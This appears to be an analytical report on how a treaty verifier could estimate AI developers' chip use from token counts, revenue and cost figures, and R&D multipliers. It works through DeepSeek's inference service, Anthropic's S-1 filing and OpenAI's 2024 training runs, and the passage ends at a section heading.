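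A chip writing 21 tokens a second for each user has 48 milliseconds to produce one token for every user in its batch. An H800's memory can move at most 3.35 terabytes a second, and at 30% of that rate it moves about 48 gigabytes in the time available. If a group of 100 chips shares the model at one byte per parameter, each chip uses 6.7 gigabytes of this traffic for parameters, which leaves about 41 gigabytes for users' caches.

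Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply about 35 kilobytes of cache for each token of context at 8 bits per number. DeepSeek's models compress the cache by the same method but use 16-bit numbers for the core of the attention calculation, so 70 kilobytes is a better guess. At 4,989 tokens of context, each user has a cache of about 350 megabytes, and one chip can serve about 118 users, who together receive 2,470 tokens a second. The whole service wrote 1.94 million tokens a second, which takes 787 chips, or 98 nodes. With 8-bit caches, it would take about half as many chips.

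A verifier could also use measured speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source team's attempt to match DeepSeek's system on 12 nodes of eight H100s, with some nodes reading input and others writing output. The team reached 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per node. At those speeds, DeepSeek's day of traffic would have taken 146 nodes.

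| Method | Nodes for reading | Nodes for writing | Total | Share of actual nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations at 35% of 16-bit peak | 81 | 51 | 133 | 59% |
| Separate computing and memory limits | 22 | 98 | 120 | 53% |
| LMSYS's measured speeds | 59 | 87 | 146 | 64% |
| DeepSeek's account | 95 | 131 | 227 | 100% |

Each prediction is too low by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, which is a good result for a calculation that starts from chip and model specifications. The direction of the error makes sense. LMSYS measured a system under full load with prompts of about 2,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek had longer contexts and real customers, whose requests arrive unevenly. A live service also needs spare chips so that a sudden rush doesn't slow everyone down.

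The errors are larger for reading and writing separately than for the totals. Counting operations gives close to the right number of nodes for reading but less than half the number needed for writing, because the count leaves out the memory limit. Using the separate limits gives a much better estimate for writing but a poor one for reading, where DeepSeek's chips reached about 15% of their 8-bit peak instead of the assumed 65%.

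A verifier could also get nearly the right answer by mistake. Treating all 776 billion tokens as new, as if DeepSeek had no cache, gives 1,899 chips by the operation count, only 5% above the true figure. This estimate counts work that the cache avoids but makes no allowance for memory and spare capacity, and the two errors happen to nearly cancel. They would not cancel with a different mix of tokens, so one accurate prediction is weak evidence that the method will work for another developer.

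DeepSeek reported these figures itself, but they are plausible because LMSYS, an outside team, got higher speeds per node from very similar chips. The figures cover a single day and a service that is small by today's standards. On average, the service used fewer chips than the 2,048 that trained V3, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

### Busy hours and quiet hours

DeepSeek's service used 278 nodes at its busiest, 23% more than the average. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) describes a load that was high by day and low at night, when the company moved nodes to research and training. A budget for that day should therefore allocate 43,536 chip-hours to serving, the amount it used. Allocating 278 nodes to serving around the clock would give 53,376 chip-hours and count almost 10,000 of them twice, once as serving and again as the research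 and training that ran on the same chips at night.

A developer that cannot move chips between jobs would need enough of them to meet peak demand all day, and the extra hours would count as idle time in the budget. Outsiders rarely know whether a company can move its chips. The verifier should assume that chips move freely and use average demand for the shortfall test, but it has to allow for peak demand in the remainder test.

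The 23% is a ratio of nodes, and traffic may have varied more widely. Companies can also limit use at busy times, which keeps their peak below what customer demand alone would suggest. When computing power ran short in 2026, Anthropic told subscribers that their usage limits would run down faster at busy times, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*.

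### Public token counts in 2026

The best-known count comes from Google. Epoch AI reported in May that Google claimed to process 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, or a little over 3 quadrillion (3 × 10^15) a month. Epoch AI thinks this total very likely combines input and output. At eight input tokens for every output token, Google would generate about 130 million output tokens a second. Even if Google answered every request with a trillion-parameter model, it would need less than 1% of the capacity that Epoch AI calculated for the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at that ratio.

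*AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that token demand rose from about 6 million a minute in October 2025 to roughly 15 billion by March 2026. The article doesn't name a company, but the numbers appear to describe OpenAI's API, the paid interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The October figure was almost certainly 6 billion, which makes the rise 2.5-fold rather than 2,500-fold. A verifier who copied the misprint would underestimate the chips needed for OpenAI's October API traffic by a factor of 1,000.

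Fifteen billion tokens a minute is 250 million a second, about a fifth of Google's figure. For the whole industry, Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

The method that worked on DeepSeek can't be applied directly to any of these totals, because they don't separate new input, cached input and output. Output made up 22% of DeepSeek's tokens. At that share, 250 million tokens a second would include 54 million output tokens. If the traffic came from agents that read 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, the same total would include only about 2 million.

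The totals also don't show how large the models are. Google's count includes the summaries above its search results, which a small model can write, and Epoch AI lists the unknown average model size as a weakness of its own comparison. A count of API traffic leaves out ChatGPT, OpenAI's main consumer product, and may or may not include use of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Images and video may not be counted as tokens. According to Scientific American, OpenAI began closing Sora, its video tool, in 2026 as demand for its coding assistant surged, so video may have used a significant number of chips.

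Internal use causes the opposite problem, because a company-wide total can include tokens that belong under research compute. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million a second. That is roughly a tenth of the 250 million a second. A verifier who counted these tokens as serving and then added an entry for internal use would count the same compute twice.

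### Measuring chips by the work they do in inference

Every estimate so far has depended on how well a particular chip runs a particular model. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes the Inference Performance Index, which he developed at Epoch AI, as a better common unit than peak computing speed. It also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity that Epoch AI reported, compared with 2.6-fold for peak speed, comes from this index.

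The Russian technology site iXBT describes the index in more detail in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("The combined capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year"). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once if each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Memory therefore matters much more than it did in DeepSeek's 2025 service, where the average context was about 5,000 tokens. The 4.6-fold growth, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, compares all the chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with the total a year earlier.

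Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, GB200, B300 and GB300, supplied 73% of the inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak computing speed. Per H100e, Blackwell chips therefore had about 2.7 times the inference capacity of other chips, on average. If a declaration gave only a total in H100e, the verifier would not know whether the fleet could serve a claimed volume of use, so the declaration needs to list the chips by type.

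Even when the chip types are known, the index only models what chips can do and doesn't account for software quality. It rates one GB300 as equal to eight H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a newer open model, the GB300's measured throughput was about half of what the index predicted. Nvidia's own benchmark results on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model give the GB300 a much larger advantage than the index does, with 57.5 simultaneous agents on each GB300 and 1.4 on each H200, a ratio of 41. Nvidia has an interest in making its newest product look good, and it tested a different model with its own software. Still, the 8-fold and 41-fold advantages are hard to reconcile, and a verifier who had to convert H200s into GB300s could reasonably choose either.

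### How far off an estimate can be

Benchmarks of other chips show errors just as large. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), by the investment firm Wing VC, cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 running DeepSeek's R1 model produced 941 tokens a second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack of 72 linked chips. It also reports that an AMD chip went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on one model between February and May 2026, after three changes to open-source software. On DeepSeek V4, SemiAnalysis records that AMD's engineers achieved an improvement of more than 100-fold in the first 26 days.

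| What the verifier may not know | Comparison | Difference in tokens per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity and losses in a live service | DeepSeek's nodes against three predictions | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| How the chips are linked | B200 in an 8-chip server or a 72-chip rack | 4.4 times |
| How good the software is | AMD chip in February and May 2026 | 19 times |
| Length of the context | 8,000 or 128,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | 40 times |

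Multiplying these factors together would exaggerate the error. Developers that spend billions of dollars a year on chips have strong reasons to use good software and fast links, so the slow results in the table are unlikely for the companies that matter most to a treaty. Early figures for a newly released model on unfamiliar chips are less reliable. Context length is different because it depends on what customers do, and no developer can engineer it away.

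Traffic of 250 million tokens a second seems to belong to OpenAI's API. If it all went to a model like Kimi K2.6 on GB200 racks, with eight input tokens for every output token, 70 racks would be enough at Epoch AI's corrected speed. That is about 5,000 chips, or 12,700 H100e. At the speed DeepSeek actually achieved, counting all its tokens, the same traffic would take about 50,000 H800s. If OpenAI's average model had ten times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's, and the chips needed rose in proportion, it would take about 500,000 H800s.

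OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, so this one service might have used from under 1% to 29% of a fleet that size. In a shortfall test, the low figure adds almost nothing to the known uses, while in a remainder test the high figure could cover several training runs the size of Grok 4's.

Most of this 40-fold range comes from what OpenAI hasn't published. DeepSeek published its token counts by kind, and its model designs and chip type were public, so three different predictions came within a factor of two of the true figure. A developer could supply the same few numbers for each of its main models without publishing the models themselves. If the verifier then doubled the calculated number of chips to allow for a live service, its estimate for serving would be about as precise as Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet. Without those numbers, an outsider needs another measure of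 use, such as what customers pay.

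## Can revenue and prices stand in for usage figures?

Many customers pay for AI models by the token, so outsiders can partly infer how much people use a developer's models from its revenue. Revenue figures are easier to find than token counts because companies report them to investors. A verifier can estimate the number of chips in use from revenue in two ways.

The price route goes through tokens:

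tokens = revenue ÷ average price per token

The verifier then converts the tokens into chips, as in the DeepSeek example. The cost route skips tokens and starts from what the developer spent:

chip-hours = revenue × serving cost per dollar of revenue ÷ price of a chip-hour

If the developer publishes its serving cost, the verifier can divide that by the price of a chip-hour and ignore revenue altogether.

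Suppose a developer earns $1 billion in a quarter. If it spends 40 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue and pays $2 per chip-hour, it bought 200 million chip-hours, or about 91,000 chips running all quarter. If its customers paid an average of $4 per million tokens, they used 250 trillion tokens.

### What an average price leaves out

DeepSeek calculated what its traffic on one day in February 2025 would have earned if customers had paid the prices of its R1 model for everything. Those prices were 14 cents per million tokens for cached input, 55 cents for new input and $2.19 for output. Revenue would have been $562,027, an average of 72 cents per million tokens.

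A verifier who knew both the total revenue and the average price per token could calculate the true count of 776 billion tokens. But outsiders usually know only the price list, and the average price depends on the mix of token types. Output tokens made up 22% of DeepSeek's tokens but would have brought in 65% of the revenue.

A hypothetical agent reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes and finds 95% of its input in the cache. At the same prices, its average price falls to about 18 cents per million tokens, so each dollar of revenue represents four times as many tokens as at DeepSeek's average. The chips would do less work for that dollar, however, because cached tokens need very little arithmetic and the number of new input and output tokens per dollar would fall by more than half. A verifier who assumed DeepSeek's average would undercount the tokens but overestimate the arithmetic,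 unless the attention work of a very long context made up the difference.

DeepSeek also said that its actual revenue was well below $562,027. Its app and website were free, its V3 model was cheaper than R1, and it charged less at night. Dividing the real revenue by 72 cents would miss tokens that the chips processed but nobody paid for.

Discounts cause a smaller error, at least over short periods. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was $17 billion, so it would have been $17.6 billion at the previous quarter's prices, which means prices fell by about 3.4%. A verifier who used the old prices would have estimated that use grew by 47% instead of 52%.

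It is harder to tell how large the discounts are than how they have changed. The top five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If each of them got 20% off the list price and all other customers paid full price, the company's average price would be about 6% below list.

Subscription revenue tracks token use even less closely. Individual users can pay Anthropic a fixed monthly fee, so someone who never opens the app brings in as much revenue as someone on the same plan who uses it up to the limit. When Anthropic made limits run down faster at busy times, subscribers could use fewer tokens for the same fee.

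New models complicate both routes. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Tom's Hardware quotes its explanation, "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency", and its claim to have preserved its margins. If a task used to cost a customer $10 and now costs $6, the model may use fewer tokens, or each token may be cheaper. The price route gives the wrong count unless the verifier knows which. If margins do stay steady, the cost route still works, because the serving cost falls in proportion to revenue, and it looks like the better choice.

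### The cost route, tested on Anthropic

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, as a step towards selling shares to the public, and amended it on 2 November. The accounts include cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to deliver what it sells. For Anthropic, that is mainly the cost of running Claude, its family of models, for paying customers.

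The filing lets us compare a year-old cost ratio with later figures. Tom's Hardware gives the figures for both half-years, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) matches its revenue and 2026 compute bill to the nearest million. The last column of the table shows how much changed.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
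| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Cost of revenue per dollar of revenue | 88 cents | 15 cents | down by five sixths |
| Whole compute and infrastructure bill | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |

A verifier who knew the 2025 accounts and the 2026 revenue would multiply $16.29 billion by 0.88 and predict a serving cost of $14.3 billion. That is six times the reported cost of revenue and 1.6 times Anthropic's total spending on computing.

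At $2 per chip-hour, $14.3 billion would pay for 1.64 million H100e over the 181 days. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 was 1.19 million. The verifier might therefore accuse Anthropic of hiding chips when the only error was the use of an old ratio. Knowing the total compute bill of $8.95 billion would reveal the error but not the correct figure for serving. Even if serving had taken the whole bill, it would have needed about 1.03 million H100e, almost four times the figure from the reported cost.

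Professional analysts also overestimated the cost. PitchBook, which sells data on private investments, inferred from computing data in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, and for the half-year it was about 85%. A 44% margin on the second quarter's revenue of $11.6 billion would mean a cost of revenue of about $6.5 billion. But Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $2.08 per dollar of computing, so its whole compute bill was about $5.6 billion. Part of the gap may come from definitions. If PitchBook counted the fees that Anthropic pays to partners, the comparable margin would be nearer the 66% that Tom's Hardware calculates after partner fees and marketing.

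Better chips explain some of the fall in cost per dollar of revenue. Inference capacity per H100e rose almost 80% in a year across the world's stock. If Anthropic's chips improved as much and cost the same per H100e-hour, the same work would have cost a little over half as much. Cost per dollar of revenue fell to a sixth, so the rest of the fall must come from software, prices, the mix of customers or how heavily the chips were used.

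Scarce compute probably played a part too. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its supply did not adjust to demand within a quarter. It writes that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company with more customers than chips can keep its prices up and limit the use that earns least. Its revenue then depends on how much customers will pay for the available capacity, as well as on how many tokens they use. If supply caught up with demand, prices could fall and the cost ratio could rise again without any change in the chips.

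### From $2.38 billion to a number of chips

With the reported cost of revenue, the verifier doesn't have to guess a ratio, but still has to guess the price of a chip-hour. At $2 per H100e-hour, $2.38 billion buys 1.19 billion chip-hours, or about 274,000 H100e over 181 days (4,344 hours). That is 23% of Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet at the end of 2025.

The $2 is a round assumption, and rental prices vary with contract length, chip type and how many chips are on the market. Long contracts in mid-2025 cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's 2025 compute bill was $7.3 billion. Spread over an average fleet of 560,000 H100e, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates, that is $1.49 per H100e-hour, within the range for long contracts.

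The same division gives a rough ceiling on the average price for the first half of 2026. If Anthropic's fleet did not shrink, it averaged at least 1.19 million H100e, and $8.95 billion over that many chips is $1.73 per H100e-hour. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 842,000 H100e, the average would be $2.45. The true average was probably lower than either figure, because the fleet was growing and the bill covers some infrastructure besides chips.

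One 2026 contract has a published price but no complete chip count. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If the contract covered only the roughly 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1, the price would be $6.12 per H100e-hour. But it also covered part of Colossus 2, and if that part provided about another 280,000 H100e, the price was $3.06.

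| Price per H100e-hour | Basis for the price | Chips for paying customers | Chips including free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | Cheapest long contracts of mid-2025 | 421,000 | 535,000 |
| $1.73 | Anthropic's 2026 bill and Epoch AI's median fleet | 317,000 | 402,000 |
| $2.00 | Round assumption | 274,000 | 348,000 |
| $2.45 | The same bill and the low end of Epoch AI's interval | 224,000 | 284,000 |
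| $3.06 | Colossus contract, if it covered 560,000 H100e | 179,000 | 227,000 |

The Colossus price is too high for the half-year as a whole, since Anthropic signed that contract only in May and paid less for most of its capacity. From the third quarter, a verifier would have to account for such prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on short-term capacity, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its total bill for the quarter was $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

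If the short-term chips cost $3.06 an hour and the rest $1.60, the quarter's spending would have bought about 4.7 billion chip-hours. A verifier who applied $1.60 to the whole bill would get 6.2 billion, nearly a third too many. The effect also shows in revenue per dollar of computing, which fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.71 in the third. Anthropic expects its use of short-term capacity to keep growing in the near term, so a rate that fits one quarter may not fit the next.

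A price taken from Anthropic's bill and Epoch AI's fleet estimate also can't be used to check that estimate, or a declaration that matches it. Serving was about 27% of the bill, so converting the serving cost at that price gives about 27% of the estimated fleet, whether or not the estimate is right. To check either figure, the verifier needs a price from contracts or the wider rental market.

### Costs and revenue in the wrong place

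Even with the correct hourly price per chip, a chip count estimated from a company's reported costs covers only the use included in those costs. Anthropic's cost of revenue excludes free use of Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost up to $640 million in the first half of 2026. Adding that full amount would raise the serving cost by 27% and, at $2 per chip-hour, the estimated number of chips from 274,000 to 348,000.

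Anthropic also decides how to divide the cost of its shared chips between serving and research, and it doesn't disclose its method. A company about to sell shares has a reason to understate the cost of serving, since investors watch gross margin. A company hiding a training run would have a reason to overstate it, because chip-hours booked as serving need no other explanation. An auditor might catch either misstatement, but the half-year accounts are unaudited.

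Cost of revenue can include expenses that buy no chip-hours, such as payment processing or customer support, and these make the chip estimate too high. Financing can make it too low. Anthropic has signed five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom for about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest. If its accounts record the interest as a financing cost, cost of revenue will understate what the leased chips cost.

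For a developer that owns its chips, as Google and Meta do, the largest cost is depreciation, the yearly share of the purchase price. If a chip costs $35,000 including its share of the server and network, depreciation comes to 80 cents an hour over five years, or $1.33 over three. Dividing the developer's serving cost by a market rent of $2 an hour would therefore give too few chips, and the undercount would be larger with five-year depreciation.

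Reported revenue depends on how a company accounts for resale. Customers can buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports, and Anthropic's fees to all its partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. The company counts those fees as an expense, which suggests that its revenue includes the full price customers paid. If it had subtracted that increase in fees from revenue instead, revenue would have been 17% lower for the same tokens.

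Two developers can report different revenue for the same use. OpenAI's 2025 revenue reportedly included $303 million from Microsoft, or 2.3% of the total. If that was Microsoft's payment for selling OpenAI's models on Azure, it was small compared with the computing involved, which Epoch AI thinks could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. A verifier working from OpenAI's revenue would then miss most of the chips serving Azure customers, which matters if the declaration includes those chips.

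### OpenAI's reported accounts

OpenAI had not published a prospectus, but the writer Ed Zitron made public figures from its audited 2025 accounts. The Financial Times verified them, according to capefearadvisors. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion and its total costs were $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

The published figures don't give cost of revenue in dollars, but they do limit it. Microsoft received about 81% of cost of revenue and close to half of all costs, or roughly $17 billion in total. Since that total includes Microsoft's 81% share, cost of revenue can't have been much more than $21 billion. This ceiling is too high to help with the budget, because at $2 an hour it would buy 10.5 billion chip-hours, and OpenAI's average fleet could supply only about 7.9 billion in the year.

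Anthropic's cost ratio doesn't help much in estimating how much of OpenAI's fleet went to serving. At 88 cents per dollar of revenue, OpenAI would have spent about $11.5 billion on serving, enough to pay for 654,000 H100e all year, or 73% of the average fleet. At 15 cents, it would have spent $1.9 billion, enough for 109,000 H100e, or 12% of the fleet. The accounts don't show which ratio is closer, and OpenAI's many free users could make either one misleading.

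Payments to Microsoft are also a poor measure of chips. The $17 billion is about as much as OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing from all its suppliers ($16.3 billion), which included Oracle and CoreWeave. Either OpenAI spent more on computing than reported, or some of the $17 billion paid for something else. OpenAI owed Microsoft a share of its revenue in 2025, and that payment buys no chip-hours.

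### When a price gives a usable bound

Revenue puts a ceiling on serving compute only if the developer doesn't sell at a loss, and a young company that subsidises its users could exceed that ceiling. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's cost of serving paying customers plus the highest estimate for free use came to 98% of its revenue. At $2 an hour per H100e, treating all its revenue as serving cost would have given a ceiling of 134,000 H100e, against 131,000 from the costs themselves. A year later the ceiling was 1.87 million H100e, against 348,000 from the costs.

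Prices work better for open models, which anyone can download and run. When many companies sell access to the same model, none can charge far above its costs for long, and few will keep selling below them. The market price per token is then a reasonable estimate of what serving costs an efficient provider, including its overheads. A verifier could use it to estimate serving costs for a developer whose model has a similar size and design. The verifier can't do the same with the price of a closed model that customers can't get elsewhere.

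For the shortfall test, the verifier needs a minimum chip count, and revenue alone gives a low one. If the highest believable margin is 95% and the highest average price is $2.45 per chip-hour, Anthropic's $16.29 billion in revenue would require at least 76,000 H100e for paying customers. That is about 6% of its estimated fleet at the end of 2025, so almost any declaration would pass.

The reported cost of revenue narrows the range considerably. At prices from $1.30 to $2.45, with free use either left out or counted in full, Anthropic's serving took between 224,000 and 535,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. The high estimate is 2.4 times the low one, compared with 40 times for OpenAI's API traffic when only the token total was known. The upper end is less certain because Anthropic may have paid less than $1.30 under its large contracts for Google and Amazon chips.

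Price is most useful when the verifier applies it to the whole compute bill, because that total doesn't depend on how the company divides its costs. Suppose Anthropic had declared an average of 500,000 H100e for the third quarter of 2026. Its $9.9 billion bill would mean a price of almost $9 per H100e-hour, well above even the highest reading of the Colossus contract. Either the company paid an unusually high price, or much of the money went on something other than chips, or the declaration was incomplete. Contracts and invoices could settle which. The test works best on developers that rent their chips, because an owner's bill for one quarter may include chips that will run for years.

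## How much compute do research and parallel training runs take?

Anthropic spent about a quarter of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers. Most of the rest went on research and development (R&D), which covers both final training runs and research compute. A verifier can't work out R&D compute from token counts or revenue, because developers don't sell their experiments to customers. The available evidence is a few developers' accounts, some of them leaked, and analysts' estimates based on them.

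### How developers have divided their compute

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute to train models and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years", so this was only one year's share of the cost. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added research to training, because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguished the two, and got $5 billion for R&D. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, R&D came to $7 billion.

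The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch AI thinks the totals are about right, partly because spending $1.8 billion on inference against $3.7 billion of revenue gives a plausible margin. The $1.8 billion probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Half of its average fleet that year would be about 450,000 H100e. An earlier estimate, which applied Anthropic's cost ratios to OpenAI's revenue, put inference anywhere from 12% to 73% of the fleet.

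Epoch AI based its figures for Anthropic's 2025 spending on reports in The Information, a technology news site. The reports gave $4.1 billion for training and a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies $2.7 billion for inference. The total of $6.8 billion is 7% below the $7.3 billion that thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal. This supports the total but not the split between training and inference.

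| Developer and period | All compute | Inference | R&D | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $5.0 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.02 billion, plus up to $0.12 billion of free use | at least $1.20 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion, plus up to $0.64 billion of free use | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% |

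The last two rows come from Tom's Hardware, which took Anthropic's total bill and subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free use could have cost. The remainder went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. At $2 per chip-hour, $5.93 billion buys almost 3 billion chip-hours, or about 680,000 H100e running for the half-year. That is enough for seven training runs the size of Grok 4's.

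OpenAI's R&D share fell from about three quarters to a half in one year, while Anthropic's rose by about 15 percentage points. A verifier who applied Anthropic's 2025 share to its 2026 bill would have underestimated R&D by about $1.3 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about 660 million chip-hours, or 1.7 training runs the size of Grok's.

Shares of spending can also differ from shares of chip-hours, because chip prices vary. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier, which puts it at about $18.8 billion. About half of third-quarter spending went on short-term capacity. At the prices assumed earlier for that quarter, $3.06 an hour for short-term chips and $1.60 for the rest, that half bought only 35% of the chip-hours. If Anthropic used all the short-term chips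 for serving, a verifier going by dollars would overstate serving by almost half.

### From final runs to the whole R&D budget

Outsiders can often estimate the compute used in the final training runs of released models, so knowing how much other R&D compute usually goes with them would help. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculated this for three companies. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's existing figures for 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, they used the R&D compute spending that the companies disclosed when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

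Denain and Wu matched each company's spending over a year with the models it released in a year that began one quarter later, because developers pay for most of a model's compute months before its release. They then converted each model's training FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The multiplier is R&D spending divided by the cost of the final runs. The calculation assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and was run 50,000 times with random values to see how much the result could vary.

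| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | R&D as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| MiniMax without its Hailuo video models | $141 million | 12.2% | 8.2 |

These multiples include the final runs. Research compute alone is 3.4 to 9.4 times final-run compute. A verifier who multiplied final-run compute by 10.4 and then added the final runs separately would count them twice.

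The low end depends on the training cost of one video model, MiniMax's Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate at $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models brings MiniMax close to the other two companies, but this overcorrects because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video research.

Z.ai's multiplier is probably too low, because the $216 million covers only fees to outside computing services and Z.ai also owns some equipment. OpenAI's multiplier depends on the guess about the amortisation period, and a four-year period would raise it from 10.4 to about 15.

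The multiplier applies to chip-hours, not FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. The developer still pays for those hours, so the multiplier already includes them, and a verifier who uses it shouldn't count them again as idle time.

### A year of overlapping runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's work in 2024 is a good test of the multiplier because Epoch AI has published compute ranges for every major model OpenAI released between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. Several of these models were probably in training at the same time. GPT-4.5, the largest, likely trained from May to September on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The table below takes the geometric midpoint of each range (the square root of the product of its low and high ends) and converts FLOP to chip-hours at 35% utilisation.

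| Model | Epoch AI's range | Chip-hours at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | 185 million |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP | 18 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 10^24–10^26 FLOP | 8 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24–10^25 FLOP | 2.5 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o | 1%–100% of GPT-4o | 1.8 million |
| o1 and o3 reasoning models | 1%–30% of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1.1 million |
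| Total | | 216 million |

The last two rows count only the extra training, because OpenAI presumably built these models on top of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Counting the base models again for each version would inflate the total.

Chip-hours from simultaneous runs can be added together, so overlap doesn't complicate the sum. Overlap matters more for the single-run check, which would test each model separately. Every model would pass, because none needed more than 100,000 chips at a time.

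OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If growth was steadily exponential, the fleet averaged about 214,000 H100e in 2024, a capacity of 1.88 billion chip-hours. All the final training runs used about 11% of that, so listing every parallel run adds little to the known uses.

A verifier who knew only the two Chinese companies' multipliers would predict that OpenAI's R&D used between about 0.96 billion chip-hours (216 million × 4.4) and 1.76 billion (216 million × 8.1). If R&D took 74% of OpenAI's chip-hours, as it did of the spending, the actual figure was about 1.38 billion. That falls within the predicted range, which is encouraging given that the multipliers come from companies that spent less than a twentieth as much.

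OpenAI's own multiplier gives a worse estimate. Multiplying 216 million chip-hours by 10.4 gives 2.25 billion, more than the whole fleet could supply, so a verifier might conclude that OpenAI had undeclared chips. The estimate is too high because of a difference in prices. Denain and Wu's method values final runs at around $2 per chip-hour, but OpenAI's $6.8 billion for 1.88 billion chip-hours works out to $3.60. Either OpenAI paid well above the market rate or it had more chips than its power figures imply. Its R&D used about 6.4 times as many chip-hours as its final runs.

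Applying the multiplier to too short a period can cause the same false alarm. GPT-4.5 trained for about four months on some 63,000 chips, roughly a third of OpenAI's fleet in mid-2024. Multiplying those chips by even the lowest multiplier gives 280,000 H100e, far more than the roughly 200,000 OpenAI had at the time. Developers do much of their research before and after a big run, so the multiplier is only meaningful over a year or so.

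### Why last year's multiplier may not fit this year

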